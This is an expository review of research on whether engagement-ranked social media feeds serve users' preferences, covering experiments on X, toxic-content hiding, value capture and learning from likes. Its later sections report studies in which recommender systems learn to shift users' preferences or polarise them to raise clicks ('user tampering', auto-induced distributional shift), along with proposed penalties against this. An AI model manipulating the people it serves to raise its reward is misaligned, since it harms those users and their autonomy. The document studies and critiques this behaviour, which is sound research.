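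The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much posts normally vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People who wrote the ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47. Their posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 each. Readers felt angrier after reading them, by 0.27, but also slightly happier, by 0.12.

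Overall, people wanted to see the ranked posts slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06, but they wanted to see the ranked political posts less, by 0.18. The first result is evidence against the view that engagement ranking gives people the opposite of what they want. However, the gain is very small for a system meant to choose posts for each person. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so time spent exaggerated how much they preferred it.

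In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with people's broader values. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, matching the sample to the population on ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal achievement. A language model trained on human judgements identified which of these values each post expressed. Among posts from accounts that a participant followed, the researchers measured which values made a post more likely to appear in the ranked "For You" feed.

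They compared how a person ranked the values with the order in which the feed promoted them. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, −1 that they were opposite, and 0 that they were unrelated. Posts from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.30 with people's own values, and the ranker's choices among those posts had a correlation of −0.15. People had chosen accounts that broadly suited their values, and the ranker then selected somewhat against those values.

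| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What the ranker promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The lower rows suggest an explanation. People like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to things that annoy them. In the code that Twitter released in 2023, a predicted reply could count for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with posts she opposes may therefore get more of them, argue with those too, and train the ranker to show her even more.

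The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people over 24 hours. Only 6.8% of such actions were replies, which would be about 65. Epstein and colleagues call for an experiment to test the explanation. The main result is better supported for Democrats than for Republicans. A second study by the same team again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

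*How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, Stanford University's news article about the research, overstates the findings when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with. Users from both parties liked and reposted such content less than content they agreed with. The study is better evidence against weighting replies heavily than against learning from behaviour in general, and a company could change that weighting without abandoning engagement metrics.

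Neither study included people who had just joined. But Epstein and colleagues also counted the likes, reposts and replies each post had received from everyone on the platform. These totals matched participants' values less closely than their own likes and reposts did, and the match was worst for Democrats. A ranker with no data on a newcomer has to rely more on how everyone else responded, so her first feed may match her values less closely than an established user's. She may not notice, since participants in both parties thought the ranker promoted their values more than it did. Both studies also measured users at only one point in time, whereas the *Nature* experiment on X followed people after they switched feeds.

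### Six weeks without toxic posts

If engagement measured benefit, removing posts that people engage with should leave them worse off. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that hid toxic posts and recorded what people did. In July 2022, the researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension whose exact purpose they did not disclose. After two weeks of recording, the extension spent six weeks hiding toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for about half of the participants, chosen at random. It hid text if a machine-learning model estimated that at least three in ten people would call it toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion.

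The extension hid about 7% of what those users would have seen. Their overall engagement, an index that combined time spent, reactions, posts, clicks and advertisements seen, fell by 0.054 standard deviations. This is a small drop, but on Facebook it included a 9% fall in time spent and a 27% fall in advertisements seen. Their own posts and comments also became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

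The users spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. They may have gone looking for the arguments they were missing, or a calmer feed may have been easier to leave, as the two-selves model would predict. Time spent cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 4,120 people.

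The participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, although nobody paid them to do so. The researchers then asked how much money each person would want for a future task reading similar posts. People should ask for more if they dislike a kind of post. There was suggestive evidence that they wanted more to read hateful posts than similar neutral ones. The amounts did not differ significantly for posts that were merely full of swearing, which people found more entertaining than cleaner versions.

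A ranker trained on the clicks would promote toxic posts to newcomers, and it would probably be right that they would click. Whether this would harm them seems to depend on the kind of toxicity, which clicks don't indicate. The experiment therefore supports the claim that engagement and benefit can diverge, but it is much weaker evidence that people are worse off for seeing what they click on.

### Whether people's answers are any better

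Most of this evidence compares what people do with what they say, and defenders of engagement metrics reply that what people say is unreliable too. Economists have traditionally preferred to study choices because survey answers often fail to predict behaviour and respondents try to give the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone who says in a survey that she values careful reporting may only want to appear to value it.

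In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 a mock news feed and compared the quality of the sources they engaged with to the quality they said they wanted. Of 38 eligible people, 34 showed a gap between the two. The researchers interviewed 20 of those and asked them to build a feed for an invented person, on the theory that people have less need to look good when they choose for someone else. The participants built feeds with more reliable sources than a feed that maximised engagement, and found them more satisfying. But people may be more high-minded when they choose for others than when they choose for themselves. The interviews also left out everyone who showed no gap, so they don't show how typical these views are.

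Behaviour provides better evidence that stated values are sincere. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, people's questionnaire answers fitted the accounts they followed, the posts they liked and especially the posts they reposted. This would be odd if the answers were only for show. Reposts are public, so some of that agreement may be for show too, but people presumably follow accounts mostly because they want to read them. The overall agreement suggests that deliberate actions and survey answers reflect much the same preferences, and that impulsive actions are the exception.

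Questions about money support a more cautious conclusion. People in the toxic-content experiment had to name a price for reading more posts, which gave them less opportunity to show off than a question about values would. Their prices showed only a weak dislike of hateful posts and no dislike of swearing. In the news experiment, people said they would pay more for the service that targeted their ideal preferences, at an average of 2.19 against 1.84, but they did not have to pay anything. The gap between what people do and what they want is probably real, though smaller than opinion surveys alone would suggest.

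A second worry is that people would use their stated preferences to shut out anything they disagree with. Milli and colleagues tested this by re-ranking each participant's roughly twenty posts by whether the participant wanted to see more like them, didn't, or was indifferent. The top ten were less angry, partisan and hostile than the posts Twitter's ranker had chosen. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing posts by the other political side. The top ten also showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side.

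The researchers reduced the problem by changing how they ordered posts with tied scores, of which there were many. They had broken the ties at random. When they instead placed hostile posts below others with the same score, the feed contained much less hostility and showed people no more from their own side than the engagement ranking had. Ranking by stated preferences need not narrow a feed, but someone has to add a goal that the users did not ask for.

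People can also state their preferences without judging individual posts. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let users set how much weight their feed should give to different values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could build feeds that reflected the values they wanted and differed substantially from engagement-ranked feeds. Epstein, who worked on both projects, warned in Stanford University's article that such feeds might do little more than echo personal tastes.

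Stated preferences have another weakness for new users. Companies collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, and a new user has given none. A ranker trained on survey answers, such as those to Meta's survey about viewers' interests, therefore has to predict her answers from other people's. Her first answers will also depend on what the platform has shown her. Milli and colleagues suggest that their participants might have welcomed civil posts from the other political side, but the engagement ranker had already picked about half of the posts they could choose from.

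## The view that visible scores change what people want

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, author of *The Score* (2026), thinks that the numbers on an app's screen can change what a user wants. In value capture, a simplified version of a person's values "takes over", as he says in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026). Engineers and critics of engagement metrics mostly assume that a user's wants are settled before she opens the app, though they disagree about how to find out what she wants.

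This view concerns the numbers users can see, such as likes and follower counts, not the hidden score that a ranker gives each post. If Nguyen is right, a new user may start out unlike the people in the logs and come to resemble them by learning to want the same things.

### Taking a number as a goal

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) gives three conditions for value capture: a person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming; she spends time in a setting that presents an explicit, usually simplified version of some value; and that version, exactly as given, comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life.

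Suppose a woman joins a gardening forum to learn how to grow vegetables. Her question about tomato blight gets three likes and a photo of her dahlias gets forty. A year later she posts mostly dahlias. This is value capture only if getting likes has become her main reason for posting them. It isn't value capture if she just glances at the count, or if she posts dahlias because she has always loved them.

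Capture can happen to someone who already has clear values, or to someone who adopts the score instead of working out her own. The second seems more likely for people who open an account with only a vague idea of what they will do there. Nguyen also discusses "application capture", in which a person still describes her values as she always did but uses the score to decide whether she has lived up to them. The gardener might still say that she is on the forum to learn, but judge each post by its likes. A survey of only her general aims would show no change.

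Nguyen explains why people adopt such numbers by first explaining why institutions use them. People far away can understand a number once someone has removed the details that only locals could interpret. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The hide, an old English measure of land, was the amount that would support an average family, so it was smaller where the soil was good, and only someone with local knowledge could say how much land that was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so an official in a distant capital can add up acres and compare estates, but he can't work out from the total how many families the land can feed.

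Anyone can compare their like count with somebody else's, because a like from a close friend and one from a bored stranger each add one to the total. Nguyen thinks people trust such figures partly because they are easy to understand. Knowing exactly how well one has done is also a relief, since most things people care about never give them a clear result. And if everyone nearby cares about the same number, nobody has to explain why a sour cabbage casserole or an obscure comedy means so much to them.

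He cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's account of the United Nations' Human Development Index as evidence that a ranking can motivate people without any prize. The committee behind the index published a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to move up the list, although no money or other concrete reward depended on their rank. But prestige is a kind of reward, so a government could seek a higher rank for its reputation without changing its view of what development is.

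### Points in a game and points in a conversation

Games also have simple scores, but Nguyen doesn't object to those. When he and his spouse find a game at which they are evenly matched, both try hard to win, but neither reads the strategy guide. They adopt the goal of winning because they want an enjoyable struggle and can't have one without it. They drop the goal when the game ends, so a game designer can make it as crude as she likes.

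Institutions attach scores to activities that people already had reasons to do, and they choose those scores because they are easy to record and compare. Disney put up leaderboards showing how fast its hospitality staff worked. Productivity and injuries both rose. Workers called the system the "electronic whip" and said they hated it but couldn't help being motivated by it.

In *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* (2021), Nguyen argues that Twitter added a game's scoring to ordinary conversation. Likes and retweets score each post, and follower counts rank users over the long term. But most readers assume that posts are sincere, so someone who says whatever wins points misleads them in a way that a bluffing card player does not mislead opponents.

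Nguyen thinks the like count leaves out many of the reasons people talk to each other. People press "like" within seconds, and a reader who comes to appreciate a difficult post three weeks later will seldom go back to find it. The count also records how many people approved of a post, but not how much it mattered to them. When teaching, Nguyen sometimes says things that he expects to reach only one or two students, and he thinks that is often good enough. On Twitter, the same remark would look like a failure next to a joke that mildly pleased a hundred people.

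His third complaint is about users as a group. People come to a platform to persuade, make friends, find things out or show off. If they all start to aim for likes, they are all trying to please the same crowd, and their posts will probably grow more alike. An engineer who looks at the logs could mistake that similarity for a taste they had in common from the start. This is a problem for the view that users share stable tastes.

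### Actions, enjoyment and judgement

A score could change what the gardener does, what she enjoys, or what she thinks is worth doing. We can't tell which from the forum's log, because the number of dahlias in it grows in the same way in each case.

| What has changed | How it might look | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| What she does | She posts dahlias to attract followers who can answer her questions about blight | A log, if researchers vary the likes she gets |
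| What she enjoys | A post that does well now gives her more pleasure than a useful answer | Reports of her mood as well as her actions |
| What she thinks worth doing | She considers a season wasted if her photos did badly | Her considered judgements about particular posts, before and after |

Only the last of these is value capture in Nguyen's sense, though the others may lead to it. Researchers can see from an ordinary log that her posts changed after the likes did. If they vary the likes in an experiment, they can also show that the likes caused the change. They still can't learn from her posts alone whether she would endorse what she is now doing.

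### How likes change the timing of posts

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people learn from likes roughly as a laboratory animal learns from food. They adapted a model of how often an animal will press a lever. After each post, the person compares the likes she got with what she could have expected:

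surprise = likes − (effort cost / days waited) − (usual reward per day × days waited)

The effort term makes it costly to post several times in quick succession. The last term is what she would normally have earned in the time she waited. She then updates two quantities, her usual reward and a threshold that governs how long she waits:

new threshold = old threshold + learning rate × (change in days waited) × surprise

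new usual reward = old usual reward + learning rate × surprise

Her expected wait before the next post is e^(threshold − learning rate × usual reward), where e is about 2.718.

Suppose she waited three days before her previous post and two days before this one, which gets 10 likes. Her usual reward is 3 a day, her effort cost is 4, her threshold is 1 and her learning rate is 0.1. (These numbers are invented, and the learning rate is far higher than is realistic so that one post makes a visible difference.) The surprise is 10 − (4/2) − (3 × 2) = 2. She posted sooner than last time and did better than expected, so her threshold falls to 1 + 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = 0.8 and her usual reward rises to 3.2. Her expected wait drops from e^0.7, about 2.0 days, to e^0.48, about 1.6 days. If the post had received only 4 likes, the surprise would have been −4 and her expected wait would have grown to about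 3.1 days.

The researchers fitted this model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half were Instagram users who had entered a photography contest in 2014, and the others posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. For roughly 70% of the Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than a model in which each person posts at a steady average rate. When a person's recent rewards were high, the gap before the next Instagram post was about 18%, or eight hours, shorter. On the forums it was between 8% and 18% shorter.

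Likes and posting might also rise together for other reasons. For example, someone on holiday might take more and better photographs. To test for cause and effect, the researchers had 176 people post memes on an imitation platform for 25 minutes. Each post got between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. Together with the data from real platforms, the experiment is good evidence that likes affect how often people post.

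The data are less informative about newcomers because the researchers left out anyone with fewer than ten posts on the real platforms. Someone who posted three times, got no response and gave up is missing, although she may have learned from the lack of likes faster than anyone. People also differ a good deal. When the researchers sorted users into four groups by how they learned, one group hardly responded to likes.

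### Teenagers and likes

Age may explain some of these differences. In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) fitted the same kind of model to the Instagram posts of 7,718 people they estimated to be aged 13 to 19 and 8,895 in their thirties. The teenagers' average learning rate was 44% higher, but learning rates varied so much within each age group that the difference was tiny, at 0.08 standard deviations. If a platform's users became much younger, this result would be a reason to recheck the platform's predictions, but not to expect them to fail.

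Their experiment is more interesting because it measured how people felt as well as how they posted. They asked 92 people aged 16 to 20 and 102 people aged 30 to 40 to post memes on a simulated platform, first with 28 to 34 likes per post and then with only 6 to 18. When the likes dropped, the younger group's mood fell by 5.96 points and the older group's by 2.71. Yet the researchers found no difference between the groups in how the drop affected posting speed, so the posting log alone would not have shown the younger group's stronger reaction.

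### Learning to be outraged

Lindström and colleagues modelled only when people post. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied what people post. They trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. The others, who were less political on average, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane.

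If a person's outrage earned twice as many likes and shares as usual, she expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day she tweeted. The researchers adjusted for how much she tweeted, her number of followers and the response to her other tweets. The result also held when they accounted for events that might have stirred up everyone on the same day. This effect is small and would matter only if it built up over many days or many people.

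Feedback had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer. Brady and colleagues suggest that long-standing users had already made their large adjustments. If so, the effect in a user's first weeks could be well above 2–3%, though the study included nobody with less than a month of history. But people with long histories are also the ones who chose to stay, and they may have been less sensitive to feedback all along.

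People also learn by watching others. Users whose networks were more ideologically extreme expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, and responded less to feedback. Since people choose whom to follow, this could instead mean that angry people seek each other out. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, each with 120 people, on a simulated Twitter. Participants first scrolled through twelve tweets from their new network. For some, nine of the tweets expressed outrage, and for the others none did. Participants then repeatedly chose whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one.

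In the first experiment, people made their first choice of tweet before receiving any likes. Those who had seen the outraged feed chose the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while those who had seen the calm feed chose the neutral tweet by 1.7 to one. Outraged posts then earned more likes for everyone, and over 30 turns both groups chose them more often. The calm-feed group had more to learn and changed more.

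These experiments are good evidence that newcomers can pick up a platform's habits within minutes, but they don't show that newcomers adopt its values, because the researchers gave participants an incentive to collect likes. In Nguyen's terms, participants were playing a game and could drop its goal when the experiment ended. The Twitter data are similarly limited because they record how much outrage people expressed, not how much they felt.

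A newcomer may also learn an exaggerated version of the norm. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that when people overestimate how outraged individual authors are, they also come to overestimate how outraged the whole group is and how hostile its norms are.

### What happened when platforms hid the counts

The natural test of Nguyen's idea is to remove the score. In 2019 Instagram began hiding the total number of likes on each post. According to Fortune (2019), the test started in Canada in May and spread to Ireland, Italy, Japan, Brazil, Australia and New Zealand. The Verge's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts* (2021) quotes Adam Mosseri as saying that the company wanted to "depressurize Instagram", especially for young people.

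Instagram found that hiding like counts had no particular effect on users' well-being, and in 2021 it made hiding them optional. Ben Grosser, in *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, objects that a company hoping to find no effect would have designed exactly this test, because it left every other number in place. Grosser makes browser tools that hide such counts, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the objection seems right. Someone who posted a picture could still see how many people had liked it, and that was the score that was supposed to change what she wanted. She just couldn't compare her total with other people's, and they couldn't see hers.

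In June 2024, X instead hid the names of the people who had liked a post from everyone but the post's author, and left the number of likes visible. *When “Likers” Go Private* (2026) found no detectable rise afterwards in likes for content that people might be embarrassed to endorse in public. This tests whether people fear being seen to like something, but has little bearing on whether they pursue likes for themselves.

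In *Gender Bias, Feedback, and Productivity*, Freimane (2024) studied what happened when YouTube stopped showing the public how many people had disliked a video. While the count was public, women got significantly more negative feedback than men on comparable videos. The gap disappeared after the change, and removing the excess criticism had a lasting positive effect on productivity. So a public count can affect both how an audience responds and how much people then produce.

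Which counts a platform shows may matter. Most platforms show how many people liked a post but not how many disliked it, so if a hundred people like a post and a thousand dislike it, its author sees only the hundred likes. In *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression*, Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll (2023) simulated people who learn from feedback and found that they generally expressed more extreme opinions when they saw only the positive count. Their analyses of Twitter data and several online experiments supported the model's main assumptions and tested its predictions.

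Instagram, X and YouTube changed what the public could see. A stronger test of value capture would hide a poster's like counts from her for several months, and ask her before and after which of her posts had been worth writing. If she had wanted likes only as a means to something else, hiding them should change how she posts but not which posts she thinks were worth writing. If likes had become her standard, she might at first find it hard to say which posts were any good.

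### Using a score without being captured by it

Many people use scores as a means to something else. A campaigner may count her followers because she needs an audience. Nguyen agrees that this isn't value capture. Such a person won't say things that would damage her cause just to go viral. He also accepts that a crude target can be useful in daily life, as long as people occasionally ask whether it still serves them.

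He doubts that they will keep doing so. A runner who hurts her knees can stop counting miles and track something gentler, but a Twitter user can't change what Twitter counts. He has also heard many people say that they began wearing a step counter for their health and found years later that they cared only about the steps. These reports are anecdotal, and his better evidence concerns law school rankings. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied online discussions among prospective American law students and concluded that most seemed to care about the rankings directly. But employers care about rankings too, so it is hard to tell whether a student has been captured or is just thinking about job prospects. How often social media users are captured, rather than merely motivated, remains an open question.

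A score can also help someone discover what she values. Nguyen's experience of rock climbing is an example, though he uses it to make the opposite point. Like most beginners, he took up the sport's difficulty scale as his goal. Some climbers flourish that way, but he was miserable and dreaded climbing days. He began to look for elegant climbs instead and to care about moving well, and he came home restored. The scale had given him somewhere to start, and likes could help a newcomer in the same way. She might post a loaf of bread on a whim, find that people are delighted, and discover that she loves baking for others. Karen North, a social media expert, worried in an interview with Fortune that hiding likes would remove a cue that brings people together around shared interests.

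Nguyen can accept this, because his argument does not require the newcomer's original values to be better or more truly hers. He thinks values serve people best when people adjust them in response to experience, taking boredom and dread as signs of a poor fit. A like count does harm when someone keeps pursuing it despite being bored. This is a sensible standard, and it means that researchers can't identify value capture just by showing that a person's goals have changed since she joined.

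The most damaging objection to the behavioural evidence is that people can learn to post more without changing their values. A rat that presses a lever faster when food is plentiful hasn't changed its values, and Lindström and colleagues used much the same model for people. The studies provide strong evidence that likes change what people do and some evidence that likes affect how people feel. They provide almost no evidence on whether likes change what people think is worth doing, and Nguyen's case rests on examples from outside social media.

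### Growing into the training data

For predicting a newcomer's behaviour, however, it hardly matters whether likes have changed existing users' values or only their habits. Either way, the logs come from people who have already learned what earns likes on the platform, which a newcomer has yet to do.

The argument about parking charges in the opening example had an 8% chance of a reply. Suppose that figure comes from established users, who reply to 3% of such posts because they have something to say and to another 5% because a sharp reply wins likes. A newcomer who has not learned this would reply only 3% of the time. With a reply weight of 10, the argument should score 0.05 + (10 × 0.03) − (10 × 0.03) = 0.05 for her, far below the bicycle photo's 0.30. But the ranker uses the 8% figure, so it scores the argument at 0.55 and puts it first.

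The error could disappear in two ways. The ranker may learn from her first few weeks that she seldom replies, and stop showing her so many arguments. Or she may see from her feed that people on the platform argue, then try it herself, get some likes and end up replying 8% of the time. The experiments on outrage suggest that she could learn this quickly. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether the ranker adjusts before she does. The ranker also affects how fast she learns, since it determines how many people see her replies and so how many likes they can get.

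Many people never post or reply, so they have no score of their own to chase. Visible counts can still influence them as an audience. Huang and Lin (2026), in *Social Influence in Social Advertising*, found that showing likes on advertisements affected liking and clicking differently. But value capture is mainly a theory about people who perform in public, and it gives little reason to expect silent readers to change what they want.

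If the newcomer starts arguing, an engineer who checks the ranker after a year will find its 8% prediction accurate, and may conclude that it was right about her from the start. The engineer would have to compare the prediction with what she did in her first days to catch the mistake. It is harder to find out whether the change was good for her. She could say whether she is glad that she became someone who argues about parking, but by then she may be judging her arguments by the likes they get.

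## The view that rankers change users to fit their predictions

A newcomer who learns to argue for likes makes the ranker's 8% forecast come true. A ranker could also change her to fit its predictions without any visible score, because it selects what she sees. If it predicts that she will watch cookery videos, it fills her feed with them, and a month later she may have developed a habit of watching them.

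A ranker may change users only as a side effect of acting on its predictions. But if a company builds the ranker to maximise engagement over weeks or months, it may also learn to change users, because changed users engage more.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

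Standard machine learning assumes the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace this source with a distribution map, a rule that gives the data people would produce under each possible model. Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining the model. A model is stable if retraining it on the data people produce under it yields the same model.

Suppose that people watch 10 minutes of video a day without a ranker. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The ranker predicts that they will watch t minutes and builds a feed to match. Once they are used to that feed, they watch:

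minutes watched = 10 + 0.5 × t

This formula is the distribution map. The engineers fit their first model to data from before the ranker existed, so it predicts 10 minutes. They retrain it on what people do next.

| Version of the ranker | Predicted minutes | Minutes people then watch |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 15 |
| Second | 15 | 17.5 |
| Third | 17.5 | 18.75 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 |

The model settles at 20 minutes, where its prediction is exactly right. A new user then joins who watches 10 minutes a day, as everyone did before the ranker. On her first day, the prediction is wrong by 10 minutes. After a few weeks with a feed built for 20 minutes, she watches 20 and the error is gone. The ranker seems to have generalised to her, but its prediction became correct because the feed changed how much she watches.

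A test on held-out users might not reveal this, because most of them would already be watching for 20 minutes. The change wasn't necessarily bad for the newcomer, since she might have found channels she loves.

Retraining settles only if people respond weakly enough to the model. In the example, each extra predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing. If it added a full minute, every new version would raise viewing by another 10 minutes. Retraining can also cycle. Suppose a music service constantly plays any song it predicts a listener will like, but she tires of anything she hears constantly. The next version of the model predicts that she dislikes the song, so the service stops playing it. She then starts to miss it, and the cycle begins again. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple case in which the model alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

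### Stable models and optimal ones

A stable model has the lowest error that any model could have on the data the stable model produces. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data it produces itself. Both predict 20 minutes in the viewing example, but Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin to show that they can differ.

Their coin can also stand for a person choosing what to click. Suppose that without a ranker she would click on 65% of football posts and 35% of cookery posts, and that predictions affect her as follows:

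football clicks = 65% + 0.25 × (predicted football clicks − 50%)

The user's cookery clicks fall by as much as her football clicks rise. Error is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, where a click counts as 1 and no click as 0.

| | Predicted football clicks | Actual football clicks | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Optimal model | 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 |

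The optimal model overestimates her football clicks by 7.5 percentage points but still has the lower error, because exaggerating her taste for football has made her more one-sided and so easier to predict. A company that found this model would therefore move her further from her original habits than one that kept retraining.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model are close to each other under certain conditions, including that people respond weakly. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can also be far from optimal, and develop methods for finding the optimum directly. "Optimal" here means only that the company's predictions have the smallest error, not that the user is better off.

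### Why a total over time can reward changing the user

Companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions raise a total reward over many steps. If the reward is clicks, and today's recommendations affect what a user clicks on tomorrow, changing the user may be the best way to raise the total.

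Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. In their simulation, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. One simulated user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Because some research has found that seeing opposing views on social media can harden people's politics, the researchers assumed that each post from the other side makes a partisan more likely to click on posts from her own side, up to a 75% chance.

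Suppose each right-wing post multiplies this user's click rate on left-wing posts by 1.2 (an invented figure). Thirty left-wing posts would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Four right-wing posts would get 0.4 clicks on average, but they would raise her rate on left-wing posts to the 75% maximum. Showing her 26 left-wing posts after that would get 19.5 clicks, for a total of 19.9. Software that maximised only the chance of the next click would never show her a right-wing post.

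The software in the simulation learned such a strategy. For left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to identify their politics, then showed them mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter and mostly left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It could not change the centrist user, and recommended what that user already liked.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested the software on four users who were not part of its training, and it followed the same strategy. A way of changing people can therefore carry over to new users, but this result was close to guaranteed because the new users followed the same polarisation rule as the old ones. The strategy also earned only about as many clicks as a crude alternative, which recommended sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best. Even so, the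 software learned to tamper with users each time the researchers retrained it.

### Incentives that nobody intended

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that training a ranker to predict only the next click may not stop it from changing users to fit its predictions, because the long-term incentive to do so can return through the way engineers choose between models.

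In one of their tests, a model guesses two random numbers that are each zero on average, so the best guess for both is zero. But if the model guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes less variable in the next round and so easier to guess. Ordinary training doesn't reward this, since the benefit comes too late to affect the current round. The researchers then trained many copies of the model side by side, and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that had made their task easier tended to survive, and many of the resulting models gave up accuracy in one round to gain it in the next.

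The researchers also built a toy news site. Whenever the site puts an article at the top, the reader becomes more interested in its topic. Readers also visit more often if the top article interests them and less often if it doesn't. Selecting among 20 copies of the recommender made its predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so a weak model might pass a safety check that a better one would fail.

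The mix of readers also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps the audience usually consisted of a single type. A ranker can therefore become more accurate without changing anyone's mind, if the people whose behaviour it predicts badly leave. Suppose 100 newcomers join, and the 40 whose behaviour the ranker predicts badly leave within a month. Testing the ranker on the remaining 60 would make it appear to generalise well.

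Krueger and colleagues say that readers' interests drift in this simulation "by construction", and the experiment tests only whether selection makes the drift larger. They also moved each copy from one simulated audience to another, so that it could not benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

This kind of selection may be common. When a company tests two rankers for two months and keeps the one with more active users, it selects for whatever raised activity in that time, including any change in the users themselves. This can happen even if both rankers optimise only for the next click. Longer tests give better evidence of lasting benefit, but they also give such changes more time to raise activity.

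### Penalising changes in preference

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies estimate how a ranker would change people before they release it, and train it to avoid changes they have no reason to trust. They count two paths as safe. A user's preferences may stay as they were at the start, or they may develop as they would have if the system had shown her items at random. The ranker then maximises the sum of three quantities:

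how much she values her choices now + how much she would have valued them at the start + how much she would value them after a random feed

The test used simulated users who gradually come to prefer whatever the feed makes easy to enjoy. Some tastes also make users' choices more consistent, so a ranker can get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The table shows the total value of what users chose, measured by each of the three standards.

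| Ranker | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks further ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks further ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term ranker without a penalty gets the most engagement, but what its users end up with has slightly negative value by their original standards. The short-term ranker, which optimises only for the next step, shifts users in the same direction, but less. The penalty works well on the measures it targets, as expected from training on them. The loss of engagement is more informative. With the penalty, engagement is 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-term ranker, but only 8% lower than with the short-term ranker. A company that already uses short-term predictions might accept the 8% loss.

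A real company cannot observe preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated logs. Its estimates correctly showed that the penalised ranker was better. But when the researchers used the model to train an unpenalised ranker, it estimated that ranker's combined score as 7.17, while the true score was 3.36. A company that relied on such a model could choose the better ranker and still underestimate the harm the other would do.

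The method also requires the company to assume how preferences lead to choices, and the researchers deliberately chose a setting that rewards manipulation. A random feed is a questionable guide to how tastes would develop naturally, since hardly anyone would keep using one. Initial preferences are easier to apply to newcomers, because a company can find out what someone wants in her first days but can only guess what a ten-year user once wanted.

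These simulations are good evidence that if feeds can change people in ways that raise engagement, common training methods can find and use those changes. In each case, the researchers assumed that feeds could change their simulated users, so the results aren't evidence that real feeds can change people. The worry also applies less directly to a system like X's, which scores each post by the actions it is likely to prompt. Only experiments with real users can show how large and lasting the effects are.

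### Whose preferences should count

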